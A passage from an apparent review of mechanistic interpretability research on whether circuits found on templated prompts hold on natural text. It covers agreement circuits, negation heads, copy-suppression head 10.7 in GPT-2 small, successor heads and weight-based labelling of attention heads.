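The proposed remedy is to group prompts by the connections that mattered for each one, then look for a circuit within each group. In the seven pairs with no transfer, the grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels. In the other pairs, circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

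### Agreement in Wikipedia sentences

In English, a verb agrees in number with its subject even if another noun stands between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of Pythia-1B, a model with 16 layers of eight heads, that handle this agreement. It used templated prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", with 16 nouns for people and six prepositions. The resulting circuit consists of one attention head, 13.7, and 18 MLP neurons. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries this information to the final position, and eight neurons there make particular verb forms more or less likely.

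They scored the circuit by the agreement gap G, the average log-probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one:

necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_ablated is the gap after mean ablation of the circuit. G_swapped is the gap after replacing the circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and G_other is the gap when that sentence is the input. A sufficiency of 100% would mean that swapping the circuit's activations has the same effect as swapping the subject.

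| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" (original template) | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia row is the closest any of these studies came to a positive result on natural text. The circuit does almost as well on real Wikipedia openings, such as "The origins of Imagism", as on its own template. However, the team selected openings with a single-token subject followed by a phrase and then the verb, balanced singulars and plurals, changed past tenses to the present, and wrote the opposite-number versions by hand. The metric was still the choice between two verb forms. The test shows that the circuit handles agreement in some natural sentences, but it did not measure what head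 13.7 does in the rest of the article.

Adding an adverb before the verb ("The guard near the doctors often") lowered sufficiency to 42%, a larger drop than the move to Wikipedia caused. The model itself still scored the correct verb form higher, by a slightly larger margin than before, so it must carry much of the number information by another route in these sentences. Sufficiency likely fell because the eight late neurons were found using prompts that end in a noun and depend partly on that ending. Extra adjectives and introductory phrases left sufficiency between 81% and 88%.

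### Negation heads and a change of sign

A head might also help on templates and hurt on natural text. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, report something of this kind, but the evidence is weak. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates and scored GPT-2 small by

score = log P(target | affirmative) − log P(target | negated)

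To find heads that affect this score, they took prompts about abilities ("can jump" and "cannot jump") and inserted each head's output from the affirmative version into the negated one. The most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6, notably 5.11 and 4.4. Zero-ablating the top heads raised the score on held-out prompts for all five forms of negation they tried, including "never" and "can't". But on xNot360, an outside benchmark of 360 sentence pairs, ablating the same heads lowered the score.

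The decrease was from 0.762 to 0.755. A difference of 0.007 in log-probability changes the ratio between the two probabilities by less than 1%, so it is safer to conclude that these heads have hardly any effect on the benchmark. The meaning of the sign is also doubtful. Al Mofael and colleagues count a negative score as correct, which means that the target should become more likely after a negation. But "France" should become less likely after "Paris is not the capital of", and the study counts that as a failure. Overall, these heads have a consistent effect on one family of templates and a negligible effect elsewhere.

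### Heads chosen by where they attend

In the studies so far, researchers chose heads by their effects. It's quicker to look for heads with a familiar attention pattern and assume they have the familiar role. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this shortcut on four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. For the name task, Xu selected a group of heads for each of four attention patterns known from GPT-2 small, removed each group by mean ablation, and recorded how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. All the prompts were templated.

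| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Attend to the previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Attend like induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the right name, like name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name, like S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The group of heads whose removal causes the largest drop in accuracy differs from model to model. In Pythia 1B, head 13.1 attends about twenty times as strongly to the right name as to the other one, and anyone familiar with GPT-2 small would call it a name mover. But when Xu removed it along with the four next most selective heads, accuracy rose by 7 points. Removing random heads from the same layers changed accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the rise may well be noise, but there is no sign of the expected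 drop.

The heads that look like name movers evidently still matter once other heads are missing, much like the backups in GPT-2 small. When Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition group, accuracy fell to 37.6%, about 20 points lower than when only the S-inhibition group was removed, and the logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition group left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so accuracy alone hides the group's contribution.

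Xu takes the 82-point drop in Pythia to mean that the previous-token heads compute most of the answer early on. But a model without those heads may be bad at predicting any kind of text, and a test on templated tasks alone can't rule that out.

### Different parts with equal performance

Several of these studies found that the list of important parts changes with the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even very different lists don't necessarily mean the model does the task in a different way each time.

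Their task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each condition, they drew three separate samples of words and ran an automated search for the circuit on each. Across five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

Even samples from the same band gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three searches. But a circuit found on one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band, at 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own sample. Because accuracy barely changed, the differences in connections don't show that the model uses different mechanisms on different samples.

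Transfer between bands was less even. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The authors attribute this to circuit size, since the searches on rare words kept more connections. To check whether the extra connections were specialized, they started from the core that all five conditions share and added the connections found in only one band. Specialized connections should help only in the band they came from. The average gain on the other conditions was 97% of the gain on that band in the largest model and 81% in the smallest. They also copied activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In every model but the smallest, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time.

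To check that the procedure could detect a difference, the team also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The procedure detected two mechanisms in these models. The main result covers only word frequency in a copying task with no grammar or meaning, so it does not show that changes of wording are equally harmless. The seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions suggest that some are not.

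The list of important heads can change for several reasons while the mechanism stays the same. The simplest is the cutoff. If two heads score 0.21 and 0.19 and the threshold is 0.20, a slightly different sample can swap which one makes the list. The problem is worse when several parts can do the same job, because a search that removes parts one by one will keep whichever it happens to test last. Overlap between circuits is therefore a poor guide to whether they transfer. In the study of 32 variants, the median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

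A head can also keep its behavior but lose its importance, because importance depends on whether that behavior helps on the given prompts. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium are one example. In GPT-2 XL, Merullo and colleagues found no overlap between the ten most important heads for names and the ten for colors. But on color prompts, four of the name-task heads still acted as movers and one as a negative mover, although they ranked high only on the name task.

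Different heads can take over the same role during training. Yao and colleagues followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. After 2,000 steps, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried most of the information about number, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important. Accuracy stayed high (99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end), and many of the same neurons at the subject remained important but sent their information through a different head. None of ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model had the same three leading heads early and late in training. Whether this counts as a new mechanism depends on the level of description, because the steps of the computation are the same but different heads carry them out.

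A list of important heads can also look the same across templates even when those heads receive different signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and colleagues, also from 2026, who traced the name task prompt by prompt in GPT-2 small and two other models. The circuits fell into families that followed the templates, and a name mover could receive quite different internal signals from one template to another while still copying the name.

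## Head 10.7 and copy suppression

On the indirect-object templates, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the correct name. If the head did only this, it would raise the model's loss, and training would tend to remove it. McDougall and colleagues found that the head lowers the loss on average on OpenWebText. They attribute most of its effect to what they call copy suppression, which lowers the logit of a word the model is about to repeat. As far as they knew, this was the first explanation of the main role of a large language model component across the model's whole training distribution.

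### How copy suppression works

Copy suppression has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends from the current position back to that earlier appearance.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", components before head 10.7 predict "love" again. At "and", head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" the top prediction. Without the head, the model predicts "love".

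Similar cases occur in ordinary web text. In a passage about millions of Adobe users picking easy-to-guess passwords, the earlier layers predict "Adobe" where the next word is "passwords". The head suppresses "Adobe", which makes "passwords" more likely. In another passage, about a university in Beijing, the head lowers the prediction of a second "Beijing" where the text continues with "Northeastern".

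The head lowers the logit of a word that has already occurred only if the earlier layers also predict that word. To find out what those layers predict, McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream partway through the model by the matrix that normally produces the final logits. The result approximates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

### The completions where the head matters most

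The head has only a small effect on the average prediction. GPT-2 small's loss in this experiment was about 3.03, and mean-ablating the head's direct effect raised it by 0.0102. Ablating the effects that pass through later components raised it by 0.0016. Because most of the effect is direct, McDougall and colleagues focused on what the head adds directly to the logits.

This effect is unevenly spread. The 5% of next-token predictions where the head has the most effect account for half of its total reduction in loss. McDougall and colleagues took a sample from this 5% and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

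- A token from the text was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% qualified. A head with an unrelated function would rarely meet the third condition by accident, because the condition allows only ten of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The sample is selective, though, since it contains only cases where the head made a large difference.

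Elsewhere, head 10.7 raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it on. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 small also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 hurt on most predictions, although both help on average. A narrow dataset can therefore easily consist of cases where a useful head does harm.

### Evidence from the weights

A sample of text can miss rare words, so McDougall and colleagues also used the head's weights to test almost every token in the vocabulary. For the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, they computed a table with one row and one column per token:

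OV table = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

W_E holds the model's initial vector for each token, MLP₀ is the MLP in the first layer, and W_U maps the residual stream to logits. Each column gives the change in all the logits when the head attends to one token, and the diagonal entry is the change in that token's own logit.

They passed the tokens through the first MLP because later parts of GPT-2 small seem to rely on its output to identify a token. When they deleted the original encoding from the residual stream after this MLP, the model's loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044.

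For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, so attending to the token lowers that token's logit more than almost any other token's. For 98.86%, it was in the lowest 5% of the column. The exceptions include many function words such as "of", "the" and "this". Seeing "the" once does not make another "the" more likely, so there may be little copying of these words to suppress.

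The pattern also holds on real text. In OpenWebText, McDougall and colleagues selected pairs of positions where the head gave an earlier token at least about 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

A second table describes the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends:

QK table = W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

Here each row stands for a token that the model predicts at the current position, and each column for a token that may have appeared earlier. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal. If the model predicts "love", for example, an earlier "love" would attract the head's attention more strongly than any other token in the vocabulary.

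A head that only attended to earlier copies of the current word might produce a similar table, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits. The vector for "predicting love" therefore resembles the vector for "the current word is love". To test this simpler explanation, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with the current word in place of the predicted one, and the matching token's median rank fell from 1st to 78th. Duplicate-token head 3.0, which does attend to earlier copies of the current word, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for the current word and 1,910 for the predicted one.

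### Removing everything except copy suppression

The weights show what the head could do for each token, but not how much of its effect on real text comes from copy suppression. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and checked how much the predictions changed.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research had tried a similar idea on induction heads, in a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). He replaced an induction head's attention scores with a rule that attends to the first token and to any token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference that ablating the head caused. Adding matches of two tokens in a row to the rule recovered another 10%.

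The procedure restricts both what head 10.7 writes and where it takes information from. The head's output at any position is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to.

1. The QK restriction keeps the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rates as most likely to come next. It replaces all the other vectors with their averages.
2. The OV restriction reduces each vector to its effect on the logit of the token it came from, and keeps this effect only if it is negative.

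In "All's fair in love and", the restricted head at "and" can still use the vector from "love" to lower the logit of "love". It can't use that vector to raise the logit of "war" directly, or to pass on the fact that the text is a proverb.

The score compares this restricted head with a head whose direct effect the researchers remove completely by mean ablation:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

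D_CSPA (CSPA stands for "copy suppression-preserving ablation") is the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the restricted head, averaged over OpenWebText. D_MA is the same average for mean ablation. If mean ablation produced an average divergence of 0.010 and the restricted head produced one of 0.002, the score would be 80%. A score of 100% means the restrictions don't change the predictions, and 0% means they change them as much as removing the head's direct effect does.

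| What the researchers restricted | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Where the information comes from (QK) | 95.2% |
| What the head writes (OV) | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Both, for the 1% of predictions that mean ablation changes most | 88.1% |

### What the percentage means

The 76.9% is a share of the average KL divergence that results from mean-ablating the head's direct effect, measured on OpenWebText, not the share of tokens on which the head performs copy suppression. Predictions that the head changes a lot count for more in the average, and copy suppression explains those best. The score leaves out effects that pass through later components. It also leaves out any part of the head's output that is the same on all text, because mean ablation keeps that part.

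KL divergence also gives little weight to changes in very unlikely tokens, even when one of them is the right answer, so the head could change the loss noticeably while hardly affecting the divergence. McDougall and colleagues therefore computed the score with the loss as well. Copy suppression explained 82% of the net change in loss, in which helpful and harmful effects cancel, but only 45% of the absolute change, in which they add up. In the 1% of predictions with the largest absolute changes, the share was 73.3%. They attribute the low overall figure to the many predictions on which the head is not very useful. Copy suppression explains the head's benefit to the model better than it explains all the small changes the head makes.

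Most of the other 23.1% of the divergence comes from restricting what the head writes, since the QK restriction alone accounts for less than 5 points. The head may therefore have further effects on the logits that are unrelated to copying. But part of the remainder is probably copy suppression in a looser form. In 42% of the pairs McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the first. In 90% of those pairs, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one. For example, the head attended to "prisons" and lowered "prison" most, or attended to "Wrap" and lowered "wrapping" most. The OV restriction keeps only the effect on the attended token, so it leaves out some of this suppression.

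For this reason McDougall and colleagues say that copy suppression accounts for "at least 76.9%" of the head's role. When they applied the same restrictions to other heads in layers 9 to 11, head 10.7 scored highest, but the restrictions preserved more than half of the effect for many of the others. A high score is therefore less distinctive than it looks, and 76.9% should be compared with those scores rather than with zero. The evidence for copy suppression is the score together with the sampled text and the weights, which agree with it.

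### Negative name movers and anti-induction heads

Copy suppression explains why head 10.7 looked harmful on the templates. In those sentences, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared, and the name movers predict it by copying. A head that suppresses copied predictions therefore makes the right answer less likely in nearly every sentence. On web text, the word that earlier layers copy is often wrong, so suppressing it improves the model's predictions.

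If this explanation is right, the head should attend to "Mary" because the name movers predict "Mary". To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the part of the negative heads' input that comes from the name movers with the same part from sentences with three unrelated names. Head 10.7 then attended almost equally to the two names, with an average difference of 0.08. For 11.10, the other negative name mover, the difference was 0.0006. The heads' preference for the right name therefore depends almost entirely on the name movers' output.

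The same function appears under another name in research on repeated random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* described heads that find an earlier occurrence of a sequence and lower the logit of the token that followed it. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads. If a random sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head predicts B. A copy-suppression head then attends to the earlier B and lowers its logit, without having to compare the sequences itself.

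To test whether the two kinds of negative head are the same, researchers scored heads from several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, by how much each head lowered the model's prediction of the correct token on each task. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked highest on both. A researcher who had seen only one of these tasks might have concluded that the head was specialized for names or for repeated sequences.

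The match is incomplete, however. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name task with OpenWebText passages in which copy suppression was possible, they found that some heads suppressed copies only in those passages and others only on the random sequences. Anti-induction on random tokens is therefore a good clue that a head may perform copy suppression more generally, but each head must still be tested on natural text.

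### What happens when the name movers are missing

Copy suppression accounts for part of the self-repair after researchers remove the three name movers. Once no head copies "Mary", there is less of a prediction to suppress, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the name's logit less.

To measure each component's share of the compensation, McDougall and colleagues compared its direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal (x) and after it (y):

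share of component c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

The sum covers all components after the name movers. If a negative head's contribution went from −2 to −0.5, the head would add 1.5 to the compensation without ever supporting the right name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the compensation on one templated task. This figure doesn't measure how much copy suppression contributes to self-repair elsewhere.

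Backup name movers respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes the backups attend to it more and raise its logit. The weights reflect this difference. McDougall and colleagues ranked 141 names by how much each later head would attend to them if a name mover copied one of them. The copied name had a median rank of 1st for both negative heads, and of 136th or further down for backups 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2.

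The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If 10.7 lowers the logit for "love" enough, the model no longer predicts it strongly, and 11.10 has less to suppress. When the researchers hid 10.7's output from later components but kept its direct effect on the logits, 11.10 suppressed the same token a second time. This repeated suppression accounted for about half of the small increase in loss from ablating the indirect paths.

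### What draws the head's attention

McDougall and colleagues do not explain when the head will act in a given context or how strongly. In their analysis of the QK circuit, they assume that the residual stream contains only a prediction at the current position and only a token's identity at the earlier position. On real inputs, the stream contains much more at both positions, and the head uses some of this information.

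They tested the assumption about the earlier position on predictions where the head was most useful. For the tokens the head attended to most, they kept only the part of each token's vector that matched its simple encoding. The head's attention to these tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. An encoding that passed each token through all the earlier layers, with almost no information from other tokens, did better, with a median fall of 0.06.

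The assumption about the current position held up less well. Recomputing the head's attention using only how strongly the residual stream predicted each earlier token preserved 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence. Adding related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting two parameters for each token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

These figures are consistent with the 95.2% from the QK restriction, which limits the tokens the head may draw on but leaves its attention weights on them unchanged. The 95.2% result shows that the head's effect comes almost entirely from tokens that the model predicts. The lower figures show that the strength of a prediction is a poor guide to how much attention the head gives that token.

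Some of what is missing may still be copy suppression. With the improved version, only 57 of 6,000 predictions differed from the normal model's by a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of the 57, the head attended most to a capitalized word, which suggests the procedure handles names badly. On the indirect-object task, the name movers' output contains a part that directly predicts the right name and a part that does not. The second part contributed slightly more to the head's attention, and McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents.

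### Other models and later tests

The evidence from other models is weaker. McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK calculation for every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads with the clearest copy-suppression pattern were among the three that most lowered the right name's score on the indirect-object task. They also found such heads in Pythia models, but the effects were weaker.

The strongest candidates in Llama-2 were head 26.28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and head 30.24 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Their direct effects on web text were much smaller than that of 10.7, possibly because larger models spread the function over more heads. On the indirect-object task, the Llama models had no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it. McDougall and colleagues say they do not understand the mechanism in the larger models.

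Other studies have tested parts of the account, though none of those below repeats the main ablation. Kissane and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, used sparse autoencoders to break the output of GPT-2 small's attention layers into simpler features. In layer 10 they found features that respond to earlier occurrences of a token and lower its logit. Judging by the features' weights, head 10.7 was the main contributor. This supports copy suppression with a method that did not assume it. But the researchers found these features in a broader survey and did not measure how much of the head's output the features make up. They also suspect that their autoencoders for the late layers miss some of what the negative heads do.

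Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, examined head 11.10 on the single sentence about Mary and John. Their method breaks weight matrices into small components and labels each by the text that activates it. At "Mary", the most influential components responded to female pronouns and to names in general. These acted on other components that suppress female pronouns and promote "John" or male names. The head therefore seems to deal with gender as much as with a particular name. This breadth may come from the method, since Cao and colleagues also found no component specific to "Mary" in name mover 9.6 and list overly broad components as a limitation. One sentence about a woman and a man also can't show whether 11.10 does the same with "Adobe" or "Beijing".

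*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses the term "copy suppression" more broadly, for a head that slightly corrects a dominant copying head in much smaller transformers trained to sort lists. The suppressing head has no access to the copying head's output, so it can't respond to a prediction as 10.7 does. This makes it harder to argue that it corrects the copying head's mistakes.

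### Why a suppressing head might form

McDougall and colleagues explained what the head does in the trained model and offered three theories about why training produces it. The head may make the model less overconfident, since raising a probability from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the loss only slightly if the prediction is right and raises it more if the prediction is wrong. It may correct earlier heads that learn to copy words too readily. Or it may counter a side effect of GPT-2's shared matrix, which makes the model tend to predict the current word again.

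Some evidence favors the first theory. Most late heads make the model's predictions more concentrated, but head 10.7 spreads them out. By one measure, it also makes the model less overconfident.

However, McDougall and colleagues report that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident on balance, when one would expect it to become more overconfident. The calibration results therefore only weakly support the theory. The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still develop suppressing heads, though the strongest ones found were in models with a shared matrix.

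The theory about copying predicts that copy-suppression heads form around when other heads start to copy, or soon after. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked copy-suppression heads through the training of Pythia models and found that they emerged over about the same period as several other kinds of head, but with varying speed and strength.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) looked more closely at the order in three Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Early in training, all three preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its loss on general text was falling steadily. A group of heads was already copying the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.80.

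Head 8.9, which later did the most to suppress the repeated name, was almost inactive at that point. It gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention, compared with 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85.

Copying came before suppression in these models, as the theory predicts. But head 8.9 lowers the score of the wrong name, while 10.7 lowers that of the right one, and Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether 8.9 responds to other heads' predictions. They also do not establish why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to correct, or the training data may determine the order.

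## Successor heads on training text

A successor head takes a word from an ordered series and raises the logit of the next one, so "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "3" leads to "4". Researchers can find these heads using the model's weights and a list of ordered words, without running the model on sentences. *Successor Heads* (2023), by Rhys Gould and three colleagues, identified heads this way, then examined one on a sample of its model's training text. Succession was the head's most common use in that sample, but it made up less than half of the cases in which the head mattered most.

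### From "today is Monday" to a general score

The work grew out of a small study, *mechanistically interpreting time in gpt 2 small*, in which Gould, Ho and colleagues gave GPT-2 small seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", one for each day. When they applied the logit lens to every head's output, only head 9.1 ranked the right day above the other six on all seven prompts, though some irrelevant tokens also ranked high.

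Head 9.1 gave the day an average attention weight of only 0.21 and attended mostly to the start of the text. When the researchers forced it to attend only to the day, the model's answers improved. The word "tomorrow" seems to partly control how much the head attends to the day. Subtracting the direction for "tomorrow" from the residual stream just before layer 9 lowered the weight on the day to 0.15, and adding five times that direction raised it to 0.59. So the head needs little context to turn one day into the next, but the surrounding words affect how strongly it does so.

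The successor score measures only the first of these, the head's ability to turn one item into the next. It uses a list of ordered tokens in eight groups: numerals, number words, ordinal words such as "first", letters, days, months, day abbreviations, and month abbreviations. For each head, the team computed the effective OV circuit, the same table of tokens and logit changes that McDougall and colleagues used for head 10.7, again starting from the output of the first MLP. In the study of days, removing this MLP did more damage than removing any other MLP.

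A token passes if the head gives its successor the highest logit in its group. For example, "Monday" passes if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. The successor score is the share of listed tokens that pass, and a head counts as a successor head if its score is above 50%.

The comparison stays within one group, so a head could qualify even if it raised hundreds of unrelated words above "Tuesday". The irrelevant tokens in the output of head 9.1 show that this can happen. The score is also an average over tokens, so longer groups count more.

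The team found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They also found features that represent a position in a series modulo 10, so that 3 and 13 share a feature. Adding and subtracting these features changed what the heads predicted, which is evidence that the heads use a shared representation of order and have not simply memorized each pair of consecutive items.

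### Head 12.0 on the Pile

To study natural text, the team chose head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers. The team sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, about 65,000 tokens in all. They mean-ablated the head's direct effect and measured how the next-token loss changed.

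They then looked at two sets of predictions. The first, the "winning cases", contained those on which head 12.0 reduced the loss more than any other head did. The second contained all predictions on which head 12.0 reduced the loss. They sorted both sets by how the correct next token related to the earlier text. The examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Behavior | The correct next token | Winning cases | All cases with reduced loss |
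|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | Follows an earlier token in a series ("Monday", then "Tuesday") | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Acronym | Comes from the initials of earlier words ("World Health Organization", then "WHO") | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| Greater-than | Comes later in a series than an earlier token ("from 1914 to", then "1918") | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| Copying | Repeats an earlier token | negligible | 11.7% |
| Other | Fits none of these | 14% | 28.7% |

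Succession is the largest category in both sets. Few tokens in ordinary writing continue an ordered series, so a head with no preference for succession would be very unlikely to produce a share near 40%. This supports the label on text that was not written to test it.

The greater-than cases probably belong with succession, since the same weights could make a head raise both "1915" and "1918" after "1914". Together the two categories make up 62.3% of the winning cases and 48.7% of the wider set.

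Acronym completion is harder to fit under the successor label. Letters are among the ordered tokens, but the successor score only tests whether "H" leads to "I", not whether "Health" leads to "H". A head could therefore have a perfect score and also complete acronyms without the score detecting it. The published abstract of *Successor Heads* calls this combination of behaviors "interpretable polysemanticity". Other researchers have found polysemantic heads by different methods.

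The label also fits worse on the wider set, where copying and unclassified cases together rise from about 14% to about 40%. Similarly, copy suppression explained head 10.7's largest effects best. Some of the unclassified cases may not reflect any function. A head that pushed the logits slightly in random directions would still reduce the loss on many predictions by luck, and the wider set would include all of them. The winning cases are less affected by this problem, but they leave out everything the head does in a supporting role.

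These percentages count predictions, so a case where the head reduced the loss a lot counts the same as one where it reduced it only slightly. They also leave out predictions that the head made worse. They come from one head in one model, so they don't show whether other successor heads also complete acronyms.

An appendix to the paper reports a test on numbered lists, where the model has to produce the next item's number. Overall, the team concluded that successor heads are important for low loss on examples that involve succession. Numbered lists are natural text in which succession is nearly always the right answer, so they are a good test of whether the model uses the head for succession. For the same reason, they can't show what else the head does, and neither can a templated dataset.

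### Whether a high score means the head matters

A head could have a high successor score and still contribute nothing to the model's predictions. In a replication published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson list several ways this could happen. The head might not attend to ordered words, or its output might be too small to change the prediction. Its effects through later components might also be larger than its direct effect and unrelated to succession.

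The study used a model with 18 layers and a similar list of tokens that also included Roman numerals. The best head mapped about 80% of the tokens to their successors, and the second best about 60%. When the best head received "1", it raised the logit of "2" most, followed by equivalents from other series ("two", "second", "February") and by other numerals. It almost always lowered the logits of tokens earlier in the same series. This supports treating greater-than as a looser form of succession, although the evidence comes from a different model.

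To test whether the heads mattered, Ameisen and Batson ran the model on whole series such as "1 2 3 4 5" and mean-ablated each head in turn. The three heads with the highest scores ranked first, third and fifth by the damage from ablation. The second- and fourth-ranked heads were in layers 3 and 5, well before the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13. They may prepare information that the successor heads use.

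Examining the weights therefore revealed heads that matter for continuing a series, but missed others that were just as important. Attribution patching, a faster way to estimate a head's effect, ranked the same head first, but its results otherwise matched those of the other methods poorly. All of these tests used series with no surrounding text. Ameisen and Batson leave open whether the heads also help with numbered lists, years, or prose such as "The next day, Tuesday".

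Choosing heads by where they attend works less well. In a bare series, the token to increment is the current one, so Xu selected the five heads in each model that attended most to the current token. Xu then ablated these heads on 118 five-item series and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
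|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads removed | −38 | −81 | −2 |
| Random heads removed (average) | −21 | −58 | −21 |

The drop of 81 points in OLMo is less impressive given that removing random heads caused a drop of 58. Xu notes that many of the selected heads are in the earliest layers, where removing almost anything can harm the model. The random results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 points in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMoE, the heads that mattered most for these series attend to the previous token. Xu did not compute successor scores, so the experiment is evidence against selecting heads by attention pattern, but not against selecting them by what they write.

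### Naming heads from weights alone

Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva extended the approach from succession to 20 relations in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Their method, MAPS, starts from pairs of tokens that stand in some relation, such as a country and its capital or a year and the next year. A head's score for relation R is

φ_R = (number of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the top k outputs for s) / (number of pairs in R)

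The outputs come from the head's OV circuit, as in the successor score. For most relations in GPT-2 and Pythia, k is 10. Tokens are ranked against the whole vocabulary, so a head can't pass by ranking "1915" above other years if it raises unrelated words even more. However, a head needs a score of only 15% to count as implementing a relation.

That threshold is low, but heads with random weights rarely reach it. Elhelo and Geva replaced every head in six models with random matrices that had the same average and spread. In GPT-2 XL, five of the 1,200 random heads reached the threshold for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads. No random heads reached it in the other five models.

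In Pythia 12B, 22 heads were found for the relation between a year and the next, and the best scored 1.00. A test of whether these heads matter used prompts such as "1300-> 1301; 1000-> 1001;" followed by another year, with the outputs of the highest-scoring heads set to zero.

| Accuracy on the next year | Pythia 12B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 92% | 53% |
| Highest-scoring heads removed | 0% | 0% |
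| Same number of random heads removed | 87% | 50% |
| Other relations, before and after removing the highest-scoring heads | 83% and 79% | 71% and 45% |

This required removing 56 heads in Pythia 12B and 54 in GPT-2 XL, so it gives little evidence about any single head. In GPT-2 XL, the same heads clearly matter for something besides years. This fits the scores, since 38% of the GPT-2 XL heads that qualified for any relation qualified for relations in more than one of the four categories (knowledge, language, algorithmic and translation). In Llama-3.1 70B, the figure was 11%.

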